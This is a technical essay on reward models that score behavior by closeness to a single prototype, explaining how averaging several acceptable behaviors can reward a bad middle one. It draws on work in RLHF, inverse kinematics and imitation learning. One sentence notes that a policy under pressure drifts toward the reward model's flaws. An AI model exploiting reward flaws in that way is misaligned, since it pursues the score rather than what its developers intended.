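# When many behaviors are acceptable but the reward model learns a single prototype

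## Reward models, prototypes and three kinds of variety

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgments to score behavior, such as a robot's movements or a chatbot's answers. Developers then train a second system, the policy, to earn high scores. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helps most with qualities such as tone or politeness, which people recognize easily but find hard to write down as a formula.

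Some reward models score a behavior by how close it is to one typical good example. This works if there is only one kind of good behavior, but often there are several. For example, a robot driving toward a pillar can safely pass on the left or the right, but the path halfway between them runs into the pillar. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a case with two chatbot answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One goes through the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. People who compared the answers disagreed about which was better. Here, an answer of 200 words might still please somebody, whereas the robot's middle path causes a collision that nobody wants.

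### From comparisons to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mostly collect pairwise comparisons because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the preferred one.

To turn such marks into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. An earlier work of the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives it from the idea that every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and that a judge picks A over B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network's output, so one writes $p = e^{r}$ and lets the score $r$ be any number. The formula becomes

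$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by maximizing the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities the same.

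The network is usually a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

The policy comes next. Simply maximizing the score is risky, because the reward model has flaws and a policy under enough pressure will drift toward them. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the policy as it stood after learning from human-written examples:

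$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the policy's distribution over answers to prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two agree. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

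### Embeddings and the average good example

To score a behavior, the network first turns it into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Liu and colleagues report that the list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. One can think of the numbers as coordinates on a map with thousands of axes, where similar behaviors lie close together. In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it rises steadily in one direction across the map.

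A different way to use the map comes from image recognition. In few-shot classification, a program must learn a new category from a handful of examples, and a flexible model given so little data will memorize accidents. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, answered with about the simplest rule available. Average the embeddings of a category's examples, and assign any new image to the category whose average lies nearest. If $S_k$ is the set of examples of category $k$ and $f$ is the network that computes embeddings, the average is

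$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i).$$

A prototype is a single point that represents a group of examples. A prototype computed as an average, like $c_k$, is called a centroid. Using the average is justified because it minimizes the total squared distance to the examples.

The rule has nothing to tune, so all the learning happens in the map. Snell and colleagues trained the network on thousands of small practice rounds. Each round drew some categories, computed their centroids from a few images, and adjusted the network so that further images landed near the right centroid. They assumed that each category gathers around a single point, and this training pushes the map toward fitting that assumption. On photographs from five unfamiliar categories, with five examples of each, the method reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

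A centroid reward applies this idea to the category "good behavior". It scores a behavior $y$ by how close $f(y)$ is to the centroid $c$ of the good examples, for instance with $r(y) = -\lVert f(y)-c\rVert^2$.

Prototypes are attractive when labels are few, because human comparisons cost money and an average of twenty examples is already usable. For this reason, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF*, built prototypes into a language reward model, Proto-RM. They trained it on as little as 5% of each of three datasets, which was 979 comparisons for the smallest dataset.

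The other reason is noisy labels. The Bradley–Terry model learns from each pair's ranking, so a wrong label trains the network to rank that pair backwards. Summarizing the whole preferred set dilutes the mistake. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) split the pairs into a preferred and a rejected set, learned one point to represent the preferred set, and rewarded simulated robots for closeness to it. The robots' performance stayed roughly steady as the share of corrupted labels rose from 0 to 20%, while the performance of rival methods fell by up to 73% on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. The learned point is a prototype but not a centroid, because the network learns how much weight to give each example.

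That difference matters because a plain average is not very robust. In *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) added mislabeled images to the few examples of each category and found that they pulled the centroid away from its correct position. Replacing the average with a median helped, and so did giving less weight to examples far from the rest. But the weighting assumes that the correct examples form a larger group than any one group of wrong ones. That assumption is harmless for photographs of dogs, but suppose that seven of the robot's ten good paths go left and three go right. The weighting would discount the three because they lie far from the majority, as mistakes would.

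### Where scattered labels come from

The kind of variety in the labels matters, and three kinds look much the same in a dataset. One annotator may accept several behaviors, such as going left or right. Different annotators may each accept only one behavior, with some insisting on a long answer and others on a short one. Or some labels may be wrong because an annotator was tired, misread the answer or missed an error in it.

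Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses a driving example to distinguish accepting several behaviors from having conflicting preferences. A car turns left across traffic while a truck hides an oncoming car. The turning car can avoid a crash by speeding up or braking hard, but a response in between causes one. A person who always ranks speeding up first, braking second and crashing last is consistent, and one score function with two peaks can represent that ranking. If the data also contain rankings that put braking above speeding up, no single ranking fits them all. Bıyık notes that a usually timid driver can turn aggressive when in a hurry, so separating the data by person may not solve this.

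The best evidence on how common each kind is in language comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined the individual annotations behind two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of answers. Excluding pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and noted the causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, while outright errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. The samples were small and the researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, but taste clearly contributed to more of these disagreements than error did.

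This affects the case for prototypes because Rajaram and colleagues support their estimate of realistic error rates, 5% to 38%, with a finding that labelers disagree about 25% of the time. If much of that disagreement reflects taste rather than error, the estimate is too high, and a method that smooths the disagreement away removes preferences along with mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes disagreement among reasonable annotators from the mistake of rewarding a confident answer that is wrong.

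The comparisons alone may not show which kind of variety is present. Suppose we have five anonymous labels, all comparing the same detailed answer with the same brief one, on a form that didn't allow ties. The labels and the three explanations beside them are invented.

| Label | Recorded choice | If annotators accept both | If annotators want different things | If some labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
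| 1 | Detailed | Leans toward detail | Wants detail | Correct |
| 2 | Brief | Both fine, picks at random | Wants brevity | Mistake |
| 3 | Detailed | Both fine, picks at random | Wants detail | Correct |
| 4 | Detailed | Both fine, picks at random | Wants detail | Correct |
| 5 | Brief | Both fine, picks at random | Wants brevity | Mistake |

Bradley–Terry training on these five labels gives the detailed answer a lead of $\ln(3/2)$, about 0.41 points, under any of three explanations. Everyone may find both answers fine four times in five, choosing at random, and lean toward detail the fifth time. Or 60% of people may firmly want detail and 40% brevity. Or everyone may want detail but press the wrong button 40% of the time. That error rate is high, but the data cannot rule it out. A million labels, 60% of them favoring detail, would not distinguish these explanations either.

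Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general result. A choice of the first answer counts as $+1$, a choice of the second as $-1$, and a hidden tie (or a refusal to choose) as $0$. Let $\mu$ be the average over everyone, $\tau$ the variance between the averages of different annotators, and $\alpha$ the share of hidden ties. Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ exactly, but they restrict the other two only to $\alpha \le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$, and every combination within those limits fits the data equally well. In the table's example $\mu = 0.2$, so hidden ties could make up anywhere from 0% to 80% of the responses. The proof also assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either answer. This assumption favors forced choice, because an unknown tendency to pick whichever answer comes first would make $\mu$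 uncertain too.

Two changes to the questionnaire separate the explanations. The first is to ask the same person twice. In the example, two different people contradict each other 48% of the time under every explanation. People who firmly want detail never contradict themselves, whereas people who press the wrong button, or who pick at random between two good answers, contradict themselves as often as they contradict strangers. The second is to add a tie button, which people would press in 80% of responses if they mostly accept both answers and in none if the cause is error. Neither change is enough alone. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person's second answer is independent of the first once the person's lasting views are fixed, but real annotators may remember what they said. Even a firmly established difference between people might come from different readings of the instructions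 rather than different wishes.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that no estimator that optimizes an average over the comparisons, as reward model training does, can reliably recover the size of the variation between users without information about who gave which label. Developers commonly discard much of that information. They usually reduce several annotators' labels to the majority's choice, and the original release of one of the two datasets Zhang and colleagues studied left out the pairs with high disagreement.

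### Mode averaging and mode collapse

Each separate cluster of acceptable behavior is a mode, and a distribution with several modes is multimodal. Two quite different failures can follow.

Mode averaging means producing or rewarding behavior that falls between the modes and belongs to none of them. The robot steers toward the pillar, or the reward model gives its highest score to the path through the middle. Bıyık describes a driving policy that is trained on a mixture of aggressive and timid driving and fails as it tries to comply with both.

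Mode collapse means that a policy concentrates on one or a few acceptable behaviors and drops the others. For example, the robot always passes safely on the left, although passing on the right would earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term this way, for policies that settle on a small subset of outcomes when many are of comparable quality. The policy's training alone can cause mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trace it to the training objective.

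An engineer can tell mode averaging from policy collapse by looking at the reward model's scores for left, right and middle. If the middle scores highest, the reward model has averaged the modes, and a policy that follows it will crash. If left and right score equally well and the middle scores badly, but the robot still never goes right, the policy has collapsed. The robot's behavior can look like collapse when the reward model gives left a high score and right a low one because most of its good examples went left. In that case, the policy is following the scores correctly, and the reward model needs fixing.

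The phrase "diversity loss" can cause a similar confusion, because "loss" is also the technical word for a quantity that training tries to minimize. In Proto-RM, the diversity loss is a part of the training objective that grows as the average distance between prototypes moves away from a chosen value. It keeps the prototypes from bunching up but also penalizes spreading them too far. It applies to the reward model's prototypes, not to the policy's answers. Elsewhere the phrase means that variety has shrunk, which is nearly the opposite. It is clearer to use "diversity loss term" for a part of an objective that rewards spread and "loss of diversity" for the shrinking.

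## When the average of good solutions is a bad one

A centroid reward can steer a robot into a pillar even though every example it was learned from shows a safe path. The centroid always gets the highest score, as a matter of arithmetic, so the robot can crash if the centroid is a bad behavior and the policy can produce it. Both conditions depend on the task. If the policy can't produce the centroid, there may be no crash, but a rare good behavior can still score lower than a common one.

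### Why the centroid scores best

One might hope to avoid the problem by never computing a centroid. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the embeddings of the good examples, and score a behavior with embedding $z$ by its average squared distance to all of them. This turns out to be the same rule in disguise, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert z-c\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-c\rVert^2,$$

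where $c$ is the centroid. To check this, write $z-z_i$ as $(z-c)+(c-z_i)$ and expand the square. The cross term contains the sum of all the $c-z_i$, which is zero because $c$ is the average. The last term in the formula measures how spread out the examples are. It doesn't depend on $z$, so both rules rank all behaviors identically and put the centroid first.

For the robot, describe each path by one number $x$, its sideways position as it draws level with the pillar. The good paths are at $-1$ and $+1$, in equal numbers, and the pillar is at $0$. The reward is minus the average squared distance:

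$$r(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x-1)^2+(x+1)^2\big] = -(x^2+1).$$

The pillar scores $-1$ and each safe path scores $-2$. Adding a million demonstrations, half on each side, wouldn't change these scores. Cleaning the labels wouldn't help either, because they are all correct.

### When the centroid is acceptable

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a ring is not. If the acceptable behaviors form a convex set, every average of them is also acceptable, so a centroid reward is safe in this respect. For example, if one good driver starts braking 30 meters before a stop line and another starts at 40, starting at 35 is also fine.

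If the set of acceptable behaviors isn't convex, some pair of them has unacceptable behaviors on the line between them, and some mix of the two will average to one. (This assumes the set includes its own edges, because a finite number of examples can only mix in whole-number ratios.) So guaranteeing an acceptable average for every possible set of examples requires convexity.

The centroid can still miss the pillar by chance if more of the examples pass on one side than the other. Say the pillar extends from $-0.3$ to $+0.3$, and a share $p$ of the examples passes on the right. The centroid is at $2p-1$, which is inside the pillar if $p$ is between 35% and 65%. With 70% on the right, the centroid is at $0.4$ and the robot gets past, but it clears the pillar by only 0.1, whereas every demonstrator left 0.7.

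Averages are also harmless when the average is what one wants to know. If 70% of the examples of some input belong to a category, a network that outputs 0.7 gives the right probability. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, makes this point to distinguish classification, where averaging is optimal, from predicting continuous quantities such as a path or a joint angle.

### When the policy cannot reach the centroid

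Now suppose the robot drives on rails, so that only $-1$ and $+1$ are possible. With equally many examples on each side, the centroid is at $0$ and both paths score the same, so nothing goes wrong.

With 70% of the examples on the right, the centroid is at $0.4$. The right path scores $-(1-0.4)^2=-0.36$, and the left path scores $-(-1-0.4)^2=-1.96$. The two paths are equally safe, but the more common one scores 1.6 points higher. If a fraction $p$ of the examples are on the right, the right path leads by $4(2p-1)$, so any majority gives the more common path a higher score. At 51% the right path leads by only 0.08, but a policy that maximizes the score will still always go right.

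The lead also grows with the distance between the two behaviors. If the good paths lie at $-d$ and $+d$, the lead is $4d^2(2p-1)$, so doubling the distance quadruples it. A rare behavior is therefore penalized more the less it resembles the common one. This is awkward because a behavior's frequency among the examples may have little to do with its quality. One behavior may be more common just because most of the demonstrators were right-handed, for example.

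So balanced examples are the most dangerous mix if the policy can produce the middle path, but the only safe mix if it can't.

A real embedding has so many coordinates that there may be no behavior exactly at the centroid. The policy will then get as close as it can. The nearest behavior may be the good one that is common among the examples, or something odd that resembles none of them, and we can't tell which from the formula alone.

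### Other ways to measure closeness

The same problem appears in the many systems that compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them and ignores their length. If half the good behaviors point at $+60$ degrees and half at $-60$ degrees, their average points at $0$ degrees. A behavior in that direction has a similarity of 1 to the average, while each good behavior has only 0.5.

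With 70% of the examples at $+60$ degrees, the average points at about 35 degrees. The common behavior scores 0.90 and the rare one $-0.08$, slightly worse than a behavior at right angles to the average. If two equally common good behaviors point in opposite directions, their average is zero, which has no direction, so the score is undefined.

Averaging the similarities instead of the examples doesn't help either. If all embeddings have length 1, a behavior's average similarity to the examples is $z\cdot c$, which ranks behaviors in the same order as similarity to the centroid.

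What does help is a score that fades with distance, so that remote examples stop pulling. Put a Gaussian bump, the familiar bell curve, on each of the two good paths and add them:

$$s(x)=e^{-(x-1)^2/2w^2}+e^{-(x+1)^2/2w^2}.$$

With a width of $w=0.5$, each good path scores 1.00 and the pillar scores 0.27, as we want. As the bumps get wider, the valley between them fills up. The curvature of $s$ at the pillar has the same sign as $1/w^2-1$, so the pillar sits in a valley as long as $w<1$. At $w=1$, half the distance between the good paths, the two peaks merge into one at the pillar. The pillar already scores higher than the two demonstrated paths from a width of about 0.91, because the peaks have moved inward from those paths before they merge.

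Very narrow bumps have the opposite problem. At $w=0.1$, a safe path at $1.5$ scores about 0.000004, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from unless the examples are dense. Scoring by the nearest of several prototypes avoids adding up the bumps, but the developer must decide how many prototypes to use.

### Can a learned embedding solve the problem?

The argument so far assumes that the good behaviors have different embeddings, but developers could train an embedding that maps them all to the same point. For example, $f(x)=x^2$ maps both good paths to $1$ and the pillar to $0$. The centroid is then $1$, so both good paths get the top score of $0$ and the pillar gets $-1$. The same is true with a 70/30 split. The set of acceptable embeddings has to be convex, but the set of acceptable paths doesn't. XIRL and SARA, which reward closeness to one point in a learned embedding space, both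 depend on training to produce a suitable embedding.

This is a good objection. A task having several solutions isn't enough to rule out a centroid reward. But the network has to learn which differences don't matter. Squaring works here because we knew where the pillar was. If training only pulls good examples together, the network can map everything to a single point, including paths that hit the pillar, so training also needs bad examples or some other signal to prevent this. The network could map a good behavior missing from the examples, such as stopping and backing away, anywhere.

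Even an embedding that works for all the examples can fail elsewhere. Under $f(x)=x^2$, a robot that passes well clear of the pillar, at $1.5$, scores $-1.56$, which is worse than the score for hitting the pillar.

The merging also destroys information. Once left and right share a point, the embedding can't show whether the policy still uses both, or help a user who later says they prefer the left. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured what such merging does to a policy. One network compressed a demonstrated path into a short code, and another rebuilt the path from the code and an image of the scene. A penalty pushed the codes for different paths to be similar. The simplest task had two equally common routes around an obstacle, so the code had to carry as much information as one fair coin flip, or 0.693 nats.

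| Weight of the penalty | Information about the route in the code | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.691 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.566 | 90% |
| 0.31 | 0.108 | 17% |
| 0.62 | 0.000 | 0% |

Without the information, the second network could only rebuild something between the two routes. A reward model has an easier task because it only has to score paths, not rebuild them. Merging good behaviors does no harm if the embedding is used only for scoring, but it causes problems when developers also use the embedding to generate behavior or to check how varied it is.

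### Robot arms and mixture density networks

Researchers ran into bad averages long before anyone trained a reward model. To move its hand to a given point, a robot must find the joint angles that put it there, a problem known as inverse kinematics. Usually several combinations of angles work. *Learning Inverse Kinematics* (D'Souza, Vijayakumar and Schaal, 2001) credits Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) with identifying the difficulty this creates for learning. A program that sees different combinations for the same hand movement treats the differences as noise and averages the combinations. The average is valid only if the combinations form a convex set, and Jordan and Rumelhart showed that in inverse kinematics they don't.

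Bishop demonstrated the failure on an arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long, that can reach many points with its elbow either up or down. He trained an ordinary network on 1,000 random arm positions to minimize the squared error in the joint angles. As with the distances to the examples above, this error is the squared distance between the network's output and the average correct answer for that input, plus the spread of the correct answers, which the network can't change. The network therefore minimizes its error by outputting the average. The average of an elbow-up and an elbow-down position is a straight arm, so the hand overshoots to the outer edge of its reach. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.0578 units, almost 6% of the arm's length.

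Another of Bishop's experiments is evidence against blaming this on a small network or poor data. He generated 1,000 points, with a little noise, from a wavy curve on which each $t$ gives one $x$ but some values of $x$ come from three different values of $t$. A network with five hidden units predicted $x$ from $t$ very well. A network with 20 hidden units, trained on the same points to predict $t$ from $x$, did badly even after careful tuning. Its predictions formed a single line through the region where the curve has three branches.

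Bishop's remedy was the mixture density network. Instead of one answer, it outputs a whole probability distribution over answers, made of several Gaussian bumps:

$$p(t\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i(t\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as the desired position of the hand, and $t$ is the answer, such as the joint angles. Each $\phi_i$ is a bump whose center and width depend on $x$, and the weights $\alpha_i(x)$ add up to 1. Training minimizes $-\ln p(t\mid x)$ over the examples, which makes the correct answers as probable as possible. For the arm, two bumps were enough, one for each position of the elbow. The network therefore had eight outputs: two weights, two widths and two centers with two angles each.

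Choosing the center of the bump with the largest weight commits the arm to one elbow position. This cut the typical error to 0.0053, about a tenth of what it had been. The weighted mean of the centers still gives the average that an ordinary network would have learned. There must be at least as many bumps as kinds of solution. A few extra seem to do little harm, since the network can shrink their weights, though Bishop had only preliminary experiments on this.

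D'Souza and colleagues still used averaging, but they asked how fast each joint should turn given the robot's current posture. For a fixed posture $\theta$, the velocity of the hand is $J(\theta)\,\dot\theta$, where $\dot\theta$ lists the joint velocities and $J(\theta)$ is a matrix. Because this relation is linear in $\dot\theta$, if several sets of joint velocities move the hand in the same way, so does their average, and the acceptable set is convex. Their program therefore averaged only over examples with similar postures. It learned to control 26 joints of a humanoid robot. After about ten minutes of random movements and one minute of practice, the robot traced a figure eight as accurately as with the standard formula. The set of acceptable solutions for the same robot and task can therefore be convex or not, depending on what information the learner has when it averages.

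### Tests on policies that imitate

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did from what the demonstrator saw. The simplest version is a regression policy, which outputs a single action for each observation. Newer diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action, usually in several steps. Different noise can lead to different actions for the same observation, so these policies can in principle keep several modes.

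Datres and colleagues tested a regression policy and seven policies that could represent several modes. They used four navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes, and 1,000 demonstrations for each task. Each policy saw one image at the start and output the whole route at once, so it could not correct itself. The regression policy never succeeded, because it drew a path between the valid routes and hit the obstacles. On the tasks with 2 and 4 routes, six of the seven other policies succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, and the seventh trained unreliably.

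With 16 routes, those seven policies found almost every route but succeeded in only about a third to a half of runs. Datres and colleagues explain this by the smoothness of the map from noise to actions. If one noise value leads to the left route and another to the right, some values in between lead to paths between the routes, unless the map changes very abruptly. In the flow policy, in-between noise rarely produced bad paths on the easier tasks, but did so about half the time on the tasks with 16 routes. Models that developers chose in order to avoid mode averaging can therefore still show a weaker form of it.

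The researchers also tested a real surgical robot, which had to grasp a piece of bowel tissue in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive area in the middle. There was a safe place to grasp on either side, and the robot learned from 45 demonstrations of each. The regression policy aimed between them and failed in all 20 trials. Mode collapse during training left another policy using only one side, but it still succeeded in 85% of its trials. When only task success matters, mode collapse can do much less harm than mode averaging.

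Averaging can also come from the form of the policy, even when the reward is fine. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a case where the policy learns from rewards rather than demonstrations. An agent starts in the middle of several symmetrically placed goals and earns reward for approaching the nearest one. A policy limited to a single Gaussian barely moved because the opposite goals cancelled out, while a diffusion policy headed for different goals in different runs.

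Researchers built these tasks to have clearly separate modes. The evidence of the past year is mostly against the idea, which many people assumed, that ordinary robot tasks often have them too and that this is why diffusion and flow policies beat regression. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 28 common benchmarks and, unlike earlier comparisons, used the same network designs for both. Flow policies were more than 5% ahead on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that need high precision, such as hanging up a tool.

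They then looked for separate modes directly. In one benchmark, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can often go around it on either side. At a point where both sides were equally good, every action they sampled from the flow policy went to the same side. They also replaced the policy's action with the average of 64 sampled actions. This should sharply lower the success rate if the samples come from different modes, but the rate fell only from 97% to 95% on the block and from 80% to 76% on the tool.

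The last test by Pan and colleagues is less clear-cut. They collected new demonstrations from a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, so no observation had two conflicting actions. Flow still beat regression, 72% to 64%, so conflicting actions can't explain its whole advantage. With the original human demonstrations, the scores were 78% and 58%. Pan and colleagues call this narrowing slight, but the gap fell from 20 points to 8. The new demonstrations may also have been easier to copy in other ways, but given this result, multimodality may still have some effect on hard tasks.

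They instead attribute most of the flow policies' advantage to refining the answer in steps, training the network on the correct action at each step, and adding some noise during training. To test this, they built a policy that has these features but aims for an average action, so it isn't designed to represent two modes. It performed about as well as the flow policies.

Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating how many modes the demonstrations contain for each observation. Their estimates for five standard benchmarks were between 1.0 and 1.23, even though researchers had used several of these benchmarks to demonstrate policies with many modes. For the tissue task, the estimate was as high as 2.3, and the true value was 2.

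*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that diffusion policies often concentrate on one mode per observation. This matters if another program draws many candidate actions from the policy and picks the best, because the candidates will all be alike. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) restored the lost modes by changing which noise the training pairs with which action, but this didn't raise the success rate. The rate stayed about the same on simulated tasks with two modes, and on two real tasks it fell from 75% to 60% and from 100% to 90%.

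A centroid reward can still fail on ordinary tasks where a regression policy succeeds. Pan and colleagues suggest that regression policies avoid harmful averaging because two demonstrations almost never start from exactly the same observation, so the policy can learn to go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one. In a simulated kitchen where the demonstrators did the chores in various orders, the regression policy's runs varied about as much as the flow policy's. A regression policy can vary this much because it has a separate average for every observation. A centroid reward with one fixed prototype pools the good examples from all situations, so its average can land where no good behavior lies, even if the demonstrations never conflict.

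## Rewards based on closeness to one prototype

Several robot systems judge or guide behavior by its closeness to a single average, and they often work well. Most average only the endings of demonstrations, which in many tasks look alike even though the routes differ. SARA's approach is riskier because it condenses whole trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) into one point.

### Averaging the final frames

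In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) wanted robots to learn from videos of agents with different bodies. In their main task, a simulated agent pushes three pieces of debris into a target zone. A long stick can sweep up all three at once, but a gripper often moves them one at a time and takes more than twice as long. The researchers recorded 1,000 demonstrations from each of four agents.

The method first trains a network $\phi$ to arrange video frames by progress through the task. Training takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar point in a second video, then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that point. If this round trip starts at frame $t$ and ends at frame $\mu$, the penalty is $(\mu-t)^2$. The round trip returns to its starting frame when the same stage of the task has similar embeddings in both videos, so the stages don't need to be labeled.

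The goal $g$ is the average embedding of the last frames of all $N$ demonstrations, and the reward for a state $s$ is its closeness to that average:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(v_i^{\text{last}}),\qquad r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert\phi(s)-g\rVert^2.$$

The constant $\kappa$ only keeps the numbers in a convenient range, so this is a centroid reward.

Agents learned the task with less practice than with the other learned rewards in the comparison, even when all the demonstrations came from agents with different bodies. The variety of strategies did little harm because every demonstration ends the same way, with the debris in the zone. If the debris could go into either of two bins, the goal would lie between two kinds of ending, and XIRL would have the same problem as in the example of the robot and the pillar, unless the network had learned to give both endings the same embedding.

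Even when every successful attempt ends the same way, a robot can get close to the goal without succeeding. In one failed attempt, a robot arm ran into a drawer instead of opening it and still earned partial reward for moving toward it. Zakka and colleagues count this as an advantage. It does help early in training, because the robot gets credit for progress, but it becomes a weakness near the end of a task.

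### What a success classifier repairs

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) still uses the average embedding of the final frames as the goal $z_g$, but it changes how frames are embedded. It turns each video frame into a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges record the distances between them. It leaves out the robot and gives extra weight to objects that have moved.

Several failed states can lie close to this goal, such as a shoe just above the place where it belongs. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to recognize success, using the last 3% of each demonstration as positive examples and everything earlier as negative ones. When its estimated probability of success $p_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau_c$, the robot gets a bonus of 5:

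$$r_t=-\lVert z_t-z_g\rVert+5\cdot\mathbb{1}[p_t\ge\tau_c].$$

They tested the parts of this reward on a task in which a robot opens a box and puts two shoes inside. GORDON splits such a task into stages at jumps in the reward, then trains a separate reward and policy for each stage. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Open the box | First shoe | Second shoe | Whole task |
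|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulator's success bonus only | 99% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance and simulator's bonus | 100% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Distance and learned bonus | 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The robot needs the distance to guide it and the bonus to complete the task. The learned bonus did better than the simulator's own, but this lead is uncertain because results with the simulator's bonus varied enormously between runs. XIRL's reward, which has no bonus, did badly in the same simulations, with success rates of 0% to 14% on the three shorter tasks, compared with 91% to 99% for GORDON. But GORDON also differs from XIRL in using object graphs and leaving out the robot, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the classifier.

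In principle, the classifier could also help when there are several kinds of successful ending, because it can mark separate regions as successful. In the pillar example with equally many good paths at $-1$ and $+1$, if the classifier marks both paths as successful and rejects the pillar, each path scores $-1+5=4$ and the pillar scores 0. With 70% of the examples on the right, the goal moves to $0.4$, and the right path scores 4.4 against 3.6 for the left. So the bonus can stop the reward from favoring the pillar, but the reward still favors the more common path.

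Even the first half of that repair depends on conditions that GORDON's experiments didn't test. The classifier's negative examples are earlier frames of successful demonstrations, so its training data may not include any states halfway between two good endings. The policy also benefits from the bonus only after it has reached a good ending, while the distance term keeps pulling it toward the middle.

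GORDON's lowest success rate, 56%, was on taking shoes out of a box, a task in which the box no longer limits where the shoes end up. Protopapa and colleagues attribute the low rate to the precise placement the task requires. More scattered final positions may also have contributed by making the average goal less useful, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Averaging clusters of endings

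Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, also build on the observation that successful attempts differ more in their routes than in their endings. People who stack bowls grip and move them in different ways but always finish with one bowl inside another. CORE trains a network to give successful endings of the same task similar embeddings. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, then sorts these embeddings into groups, and CORE keeps the $K$ groups with the most members. In the version with a single prototype, it averages the centers $c_k$ of those groups and scales the result to length 1:

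$$z_{\text{goal}}=\frac{\bar c}{\lVert\bar c\rVert},\qquad \bar c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k.$$

The selection drops small groups to limit the effect of "rare or noisy" endings, so it removes a rare ending even if that ending is good.

If two different endings are both common, the selection keeps both, and the average then merges them. Each center counts equally, however many examples its group has. In the earlier example, with 70% of the embeddings at $+60$ degrees and 30% at $-60$ degrees, the plain average pointed at about 35 degrees, while the average of the two centers points at 0 degrees. Clustering before averaging can thus produce a prototype that resembles the examples less than a plain average does. Sheng and colleagues write that their procedure preserves the main successful outcomes. The clusters do preserve them, but the single point that replaces the clusters does not.

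Their experiments show little sign of this problem, probably because the tasks have similar endings. On nine difficult simulated tasks, the average success rate was 71.7% with the average of cluster centers, 71.4% with the plain average of all endings, and 70.5% with the embedding of one randomly chosen ending. Since one example does almost as well as the average of all of them, the endings can't vary much, and averaging them loses little. Sheng and colleagues mention that one could keep the cluster centers as separate prototypes, but report no comparison with that version.

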